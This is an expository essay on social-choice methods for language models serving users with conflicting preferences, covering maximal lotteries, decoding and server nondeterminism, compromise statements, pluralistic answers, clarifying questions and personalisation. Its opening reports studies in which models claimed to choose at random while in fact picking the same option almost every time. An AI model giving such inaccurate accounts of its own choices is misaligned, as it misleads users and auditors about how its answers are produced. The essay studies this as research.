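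Some models claimed to be choosing at random. If that were true, they would pick the same person in both orders about half the time. Across ten models and five benchmarks, none of the fifty results fell between 45% and 55%, and most were above 55%. On a benchmark about toxic statements, the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B picked the same person in both orders in 99.6% of the cases where it claimed to choose randomly. The researchers found these claims by searching for keywords, which can misclassify replies, so they also told the models to answer randomly. Llama 3.1 70B still attributed the toxic statements to a man about 96% of the time.

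Newer models did better. For Qwen3.6 35B, the average gap between the two options was at most about five percentage points on four of the five benchmarks. This doesn't show that the model can carry out a lottery, because Marcuzzi and colleagues average over questions. A model that always picked the man on half the questions and the woman on the other half would have a gap of zero without ever choosing at random.

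Reasoning can make matters worse. On one stereotype benchmark, GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 65 percentage points when it reasoned step by step and no gap when it answered directly. If a model reasons before replying, the probability of each answer is a sum over all the lines of reasoning $z$ that could lead to it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z).$$

Temperature and top-p affect the reasoning as well as the reply. If a model's reasoning always concludes B, the model will answer B however randomly the reply is sampled.

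One remedy is to supply the randomness from outside. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists one such method, String Seed of Thought, which adds random strings to the generation process. A random string can make the choice less predictable, but the model still has to map strings to responses in the right proportions.

### Settings and servers

The developer who trains a model doesn't always control how others decode it. People who run an open-weight model can choose the decoding settings. Commercial providers often let programmers change the temperature or top-p, while ordinary chat applications usually don't show these controls. The options also vary between providers and models. When Schaeffer and colleagues sampled models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI at temperature 1 with top-p at 0.9, they had to note an exception for one provider. A company that builds a business adviser on someone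 else's model could therefore change the lottery without knowing it exists.

Tests of social bias show that such choices can affect how a model treats people. In *Beyond Model Weights*, Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026) tested three diffusion language models under 24 combinations of settings. These models start from a blank text and fill in several positions at a time instead of writing from left to right. Each model's bias score varied by more than 40% across the settings, and the ranking of the models changed as well. Further training lowered the average bias, but much of the variation remained. The settings they tested have no direct counterpart in ordinary language models, but they cite earlier work in which temperature and top-p changed bias scores there too. Auditing a lottery at one setting likewise gives little information about how it behaves at another.

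#### Variation at temperature 0

A developer who wants the same reply every time instead of a lottery might set the temperature to 0. This removes the random draw, but the text can still vary because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

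In September 2025, Horace He and others at Thinking Machines Lab published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which traced most of the variation between runs to the way servers group requests. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server may add numbers in a different order when the size of the group, or batch, changes. The same request can therefore produce slightly different scores depending on what other users are sending. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) adds that when two tokens are almost tied for the highest score, a difference in the last digits can change which one ranks first.

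In an example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B's output for a prompt in a batch of 8 identical copies diverged at token 58 from its output for the prompt alone. The outputs in batches of 32 and 128 matched the output for the prompt alone. This shows that batch size can change the output, but a single prompt can't show how common this is.

This is the wrong kind of randomness for a collective lottery. If the openings of the blunt verdict and the critique are nearly tied, which one a founder gets might depend on how busy the server is. At higher temperatures, the small differences in scores caused by server load hardly affect the probabilities, but they can prevent an auditor from replaying a particular draw.

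Operators can remove this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that makes results independent of the batch and accepts a seed (the starting value for the random number generator) with each request. The same request and seed then produce the same reply, even above temperature 0. The average slowdown is about 34%.

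### Carrying out a stated lottery

A developer who promises probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for A, B and C has to define which replies count as each, then measure how often each appears under the conditions users face. Checking the trained model at temperature 1 isn't enough if the product uses another temperature, picks the best of several drafts or adds hidden instructions to the prompt. About 120 sampled replies would normally be enough to distinguish the intended 20% for C from the 10.5% it gets at a temperature of 0.5. The developer would have to repeat the check whenever the model or the settings changed, and for every prompt with its own lottery.

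Developers can correct the probabilities in advance only in simple cases. If the product will run at a temperature of 0.5 and the first token determines the kind of answer, the developer can train the model toward probabilities of 0.322, 0.415 and 0.263, which decoding will turn into 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. If later tokens also affect the kind of answer, the same correction can fail badly. A safer approach is to generate the training replies with the product's own settings, so that people's preferences apply to the distribution users will get. This approach doesn't work with greedy decoding, which can't produce a mixture.

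Making the draw outside the model would be simpler. A random number generator picks A, B or C with the stated probabilities, and the system instructs the model to write that kind of reply. Temperature and top-p then affect mainly the wording, and the developer can log the draw and reproduce it. The model still has to follow the instruction, and the developer needs reliable pairwise preferences for the prompt to calculate the probabilities. But a developer who has those preferences no longer needs to train the model to have a mixed policy.

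## Answers that would make the lottery unnecessary

Voting rules choose among candidates that somebody has already put forward, but a language model can write new ones. Suppose it can also answer the question about the business plan with a short verdict, the main criticisms and then next steps. Call this response D (the polite refusal that had this letter earlier plays no part here), and suppose that every group ranks it second:

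| Share of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 25% | A, D, B, C |
| 40% | B, D, C, A |
| 35% | C, D, A, B |

Only people who rank A first prefer it to D, and the same goes for B and C. D therefore beats A with 75%, B with 60% and C with 65%. It is the Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery gives it with probability 1. If annotators see all pairs equally often, D also has the highest Borda score, so fully optimised RLHF would give it too. Random dictatorship would never give it, because it is nobody's first choice.

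D also does well on fairness. If a user's favourite among the original three answers is worth 2 points, her second choice 1 and her third 0, D is worth between 1 and 2. Every group then scores more than the 1 point it would average under a uniform draw, and no group's score depends on luck.

This works for any majority cycle if everyone ranks the new response directly below their favourite. The new response loses to an old one only if more than half the population ranks the old one first, which would already make the old one a Condorcet winner.

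But the proviso is hard to meet. If 12% of the population, all from the 35% group, find D muddled and rank it last, B beats D by 52% to 48%, and the maximal lottery becomes A 0.08, B 0.52 and D 0.40. If everyone finds D bland and ranks it third, D loses to all three other answers, and the lottery returns to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

For some requests, no such response exists. A yes-or-no question leaves no room for a third answer, though two options can't produce a cycle either. If a user asks for one town to visit, majority preferences can cycle among three towns, and no town is a blend of the others. Tones can also be incompatible. A response that adds encouragement to its verdict won't satisfy someone who wants the verdict without cushioning.

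Even when D is possible, NLHF may not find it. The regularised equilibrium scales up responses that the initial model already gives. If that model gives D once in a thousand replies and splits the rest equally among the other three, the equilibrium policy at a penalty weight of $\tau = 0.1$ gives D only about 0.5% of the time. A developer would have to prompt the model for compromises or add examples of them to the training data.

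### A compromise text

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) describes the Habermas Machine, the best-known system for writing compromises. Members of a group write their opinions on a political question, and the system drafts statements they might all endorse. The members then rank the drafts and criticise the winner, which the system revises. In a study with 5,734 participants, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators. They did so in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. The machine's statements presented the majority position better, but the two sets did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority position.

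The rule that picks the winning draft may matter here. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze rule, which always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that such a rule can override a large minority to satisfy a slight majority. They propose the proportional veto core, an idea that Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. Let $\mu(S)$ be the probability that the text generator writes a statement from the set $S$. A group $T$ out of $n$ people blocks a statement if all its members prefer everything in some set $S$ to it, and

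$$\mu(S) > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n}.$$

The core contains every statement that no group can block. A group of 30%, for example, can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 70% of the generator's output to it.

Suppose the generator writes A, B, C and D equally often. The 40% group prefers the other three answers to A. Those answers make up 75% of the output, and the group needs more than 60% to block A, so it does. The 35% group blocks B in the same way. The 25% and 40% groups, together 65% of the population, both prefer B and D to C, so they block C. Nobody can block D, so it is the only response in the core. If D is removed, the core still contains a single answer, C (the encouraging advice), even though preferences among the remaining three form a cycle.

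This approach also casts doubt on clone-proofness, one of the axioms behind maximal lotteries. Chooi and colleagues imagine a generator that writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements for every one that insults a minority, while a slight majority prefers the insult. Under a clone-proof majority rule, the number of neutral statements makes no difference and the insult wins, and the maximal lottery would also choose it every time. Under the proportional veto core, any group of more than 1% that prefers all the neutral statements can block the insult. However, the result then depends on how often the generator writes each kind of statement, so whoever sets up the generator influences the outcome.

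Chooi and colleagues tested these ideas on preferences that ChatGPT produced for invented people. The Schulze rule sometimes chose statements far from the core. Statements that a language model wrote to express common ground usually lay close to the core, but they did worse when the model was poorly matched to the population. Blair and Larson's search for the statement that is best for the least satisfied person would also choose D, since nobody ranks it last.

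Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) found little sign in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* that vague statements win wider acceptance. They call a statement ambiguous if people disagree about which concrete actions it permits. In four discussions on Pol.is, a site where participants vote on each other's statements, ambiguous statements did not get more support across the two main opinion groups. Among statements from the Habermas Machine, fewer people strongly agreed with the more ambiguous ones and more people slightly agreed or were neutral. The share who disagreed hardly changed, so vagueness seems to have reduced enthusiasm without winning over opponents. The evidence is correlational, and language models judged the ambiguity in place of people. In the one test against human judges, the models' scores correlated with theirs at 0.48.

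Even-handedness looks more promising. In *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (2026), people strongly preferred compromises from a model that had information on how much empathy a text showed for each view and tried to balance the two.

### One answer that reports several views

A model can describe the different positions and leave the recommendation open, whereas a compromise still recommends something. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls this behaviour Overton pluralism, after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion, and distinguishes it from two others. A steerable model faithfully takes on a perspective that someone specifies, and a distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

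*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the difference by asking whether a city should have more car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want many more, 30% want more with exemptions, and 20% want no change. An Overton-pluralistic reply sets out all three positions. A steerable model instructed to prioritize people with limited mobility answers consistently from that standpoint. A distributionally pluralistic model gives the three positions in 50%, 30% and 20% of its replies.

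Sorensen and colleagues proposed the three behaviours for different uses:

| Behaviour | Proposed uses |
|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Advice, helping people check a model's output, and tasks with several valid approaches, such as proofs |
| Steerability | Customised assistants, writing and brainstorming, creative work |
| Distributional pluralism | Simulating populations, trying out surveys, studying the internet as a cultural record |

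Only distributional pluralism requires random answers, and its proposed uses are mostly in research, where a single reply is a data point. Sorensen and colleagues add that randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control. Distributional pluralism also differs from a maximal lottery because it copies what people would say, while the lottery is calculated from what they would rather receive. These can differ, since many people who would never write a detailed critique would be glad to get one.

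For open-ended questions, there is often no record of how frequently people give each answer. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* (2026) instead proposes measuring how much of the range of human responses a model's outputs cover, without defining groups or opinions in advance.

#### What people think of balanced answers

The best evidence on reporting several views comes from Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They showed 7,434 Americans answers to questions about 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. Some answers argued for one side, while others gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about trade-offs. Participants rated how much they approved of the answers, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

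| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Coin toss between the one-sided answers | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The last row is the average of the first two. Both sides approve of the balanced answer more than of the coin toss, so on this measure the balanced answer is better both before and after the draw. The spread of ratings also favors the balanced answer. Stray and colleagues assigned answers at random, so participants who saw a one-sided answer had in effect taken part in a lottery between the sides. Their average rating was 0.25 or lower in 14% of cases, compared with 4% for balanced answers.

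But approval ratings don't measure which of two answers people would choose. On average, each side rates its own answer slightly higher than the balanced one. If one side makes up 51% of the population and everyone on it would choose that side's answer over the balanced one, that answer is the Condorcet winner and unregularised NLHF gives it every time. A balanced answer wins pairwise majority votes only if no one-sided answer is the first choice of more than half the population.

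Balanced answers lose more approval on some issues than on others. Conservatives' approval on abortion was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one that took their side. Some participants objected to including the other side at all, and one wrote that the question of school vouchers did not have two sides. Sorensen and colleagues warn of a related danger, false balance, where a model presents a fringe position as if it had equal support. They suggest stating how much support each position has, but note that language models have trouble expressing this kind of certainty.

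Ordinary answers cover only part of the range of viewpoints. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) grouped 1,208 Americans by viewpoint on 60 questions and asked them how well eight models' answers represented their perspective. They counted a viewpoint as covered if its holders gave an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. On average, a single model's answer covered 39% of the viewpoints. On the gun question, they found six viewpoints, and about 61% of participants held one of them, so full coverage can require giving a good deal of space to positions with few supporters.

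Developers can train models to cover more perspectives in each answer. An earlier method combined a main model with several community-specific ones and needed another model to merge their output. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to give several perspectives in its reply. This reduces the computation needed to produce such answers, but not the time it takes to read them.

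Reporting people's views works better for the car-free streets example than for the business plan. Responses A, B and C to the plan differ in tone and detail, and a founder gains little from learning that some people would have stated the verdict more bluntly.

### Asking the user, or knowing her already

If the model responds with "Do you want a quick verdict, a detailed critique or advice on next steps?", each group can have its first choice. The groups still disagree, but they no longer have to share an answer. Each person scores 2 points, minus a deduction for how much she minds the question. The average score is higher than the 1.10 from always giving C if the average deduction is below 0.90 points. Asking is also better than D for anyone who minds the question less than she minds getting D instead of her favourite.

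Park and colleagues work out when a question is worth its cost. In their model, a user has $n$ binary preferences, such as whether an email should open with a greeting. Users belong to one of two clusters with opposite tastes, and each preference departs from the cluster's with probability $p$. The assistant asks about $k$ preferences and guesses the rest. If $B$ guesses are wrong, the user's utility is

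$$U = n - k - B,$$

so a question costs as much as a correct guess is worth.

Suppose there are ten preferences and two clusters of equal size. Without asking anything, the assistant gets five preferences right on average. If it asks one question, it can guess the user's cluster and infer the other nine preferences, for an expected utility of $9\,(1 - 2p(1-p))$, or 7.4 at $p = 0.1$ and 4.7 at $p = 0.4$. The question is worth asking if $p$ is below one third. Above that, the assistant learns too little from the answer about the user's other preferences.

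When clusters differ in size, the assistant may not ask a question that would help the minority. Suppose 90% of users are in one cluster and $p = 0.05$. If the assistant asks nothing and caters to the majority, majority users get 9.5 on average and minority users get 0.5. Asking one question would give both groups 8.1, but it would lower the overall average from 8.6 to 8.1, so an assistant that maximises the average doesn't ask.

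Giving more weight to badly served users can make further questions worthwhile, but only up to a point. A user for whom every remaining guess is wrong ends up with zero no matter how many questions the assistant asks, and such users become more common as fewer guesses remain. An assistant that cares only about the worst-off users therefore asks no questions.

In this model, the assistant's beliefs about the user fully determine the best response, so its output varies only when users answer the questions differently. Output diversity therefore tends to rise and fall with the number of questions. As concern for fairness increases, both can rise and then fall, so a developer can't treat varied output as a sign of fairness.

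Park and colleagues also used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each question as a loss of 0.3 of a correct guess. Four questions maximised average utility, while under the strongest concern for inequality they tested, it was best to ask about all ten kinds. The best number of questions didn't fall again, because the loss was small enough for everyone to benefit overall. Both versions assume that all users mind questions equally, but a question that takes one person a second may be hard for someone who writes slowly or doesn't know what she wants.

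#### Personalisation

An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may not need to ask. If it guesses the user's group correctly with probability $q$, and its wrong guesses are split equally between the other two groups, she gets $2q + 0.5(1-q)$ points on average. If $q$ is above 40%, that is more than the 1.10 she would get from an assistant that always gives C. If D is worth 1.5 points, the assistant has to guess correctly two thirds of the time to match it.

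The guesses require private data, or stereotypes in its place. In Park and colleagues' model, the assistant can't directly ask a user which cluster she belongs to, partly because an honest answer might reveal something like her financial status. Sorensen and colleagues warn that describing people by broad attributes can obscure the differences among them. Checking the overall totals won't reveal whether a model has misjudged a group. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two equally large groups, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other favour an option. A model that swaps the two percentages still matches the overall 50%.

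Personalisation can also narrow what a user hears. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' open-ended answers with the claims people make in real discussions, and finds that the answers cover fewer of these claims when the model has information about the user's beliefs. If a founder likes encouragement, the assistant may learn to leave out criticism instead of just phrasing it more gently.

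### Several answers side by side

The model can also leave the choice to the user without asking anything first, by showing her several answers. With three answers in play, any two are enough to spare everyone her last choice:

| Answers shown | Users who find their first choice | Users left with their second choice |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 65% | 35% |
| A and C | 60% | 40% |
| B and C | 75% | 25% |
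| A, B and C | 100% | 0% |

Always showing B and C does better than letting the user choose between two draws from the lottery, because the two draws can be the same answer.

When there are many possible answers, someone has to decide which ones to show. Researchers in generative social choice address this by looking for a small set of statements that represents a population. As Chooi and colleagues point out, a set can satisfy minorities without any single statement having to express common ground.

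Apart from the interviews by Swoopes and colleagues, there is little direct evidence on such displays. The closest figure comes from Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who found that their eight models together covered 69% of viewpoints, compared with 39% for a single answer. A user would have had to read all eight answers to get that coverage, and nearly a third of the viewpoints would still have been missing.

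The main drawback of showing several answers is the extra reading time. Three full reviews of a business plan take about three times as long to read as one, and a spoken assistant can't show anything side by side. Users may also pick the most flattering answer. That does little harm if the answers differ only in tone, but if only one contains a warning, users can avoid it by choosing another.

### What is left for the lottery

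A defender of the lottery can accept all this and reply that every substitute sacrifices something users value. D is longer than a blunt verdict, a question delays the answer, and personalisation needs data some people would rather keep private. Sometimes no substitute is available. If a program sends the model a thousand prompts overnight, there may be no one to answer the model's questions and room for only one short reply to each prompt. If the prompts ask for a single town or title, there may be no compromise answer either.

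The defender can also point out that choosing a substitute is itself a collective decision. Suppose 25% of users would most like D, then a clarifying question, then a list of answers. Another 40% rank them question, list, D, and 35% rank them list, D, question. These rankings form the same cycle as before, so the maximal lottery would again mix the three, giving D a probability of 0.3, the question 0.5 and the list 0.2. But a user's preference for how an assistant handles such requests is probably more stable than her taste in any one answer, so she can choose once in the settings, and the lottery would matter only for people who never open them.

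New responses can also create new cycles. A model that can write D can write versions of it with a longer verdict, fewer criticisms or more next steps, and majority preferences among them may form a cycle. If each version beats A, B and C, the equilibrium policy randomizes only among these versions. Every user then gets some form of the compromise, and the draw matters much less than it did when the options included a blunt verdict and encouragement.

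In the remaining cases, where no compromise exists, the lottery is one option among several. For the thousand overnight prompts, the developer could still pick the fixed answer that the fewest people rank last. The lottery's defender has to show that a draw is better than that answer, not just that there is no compromise.
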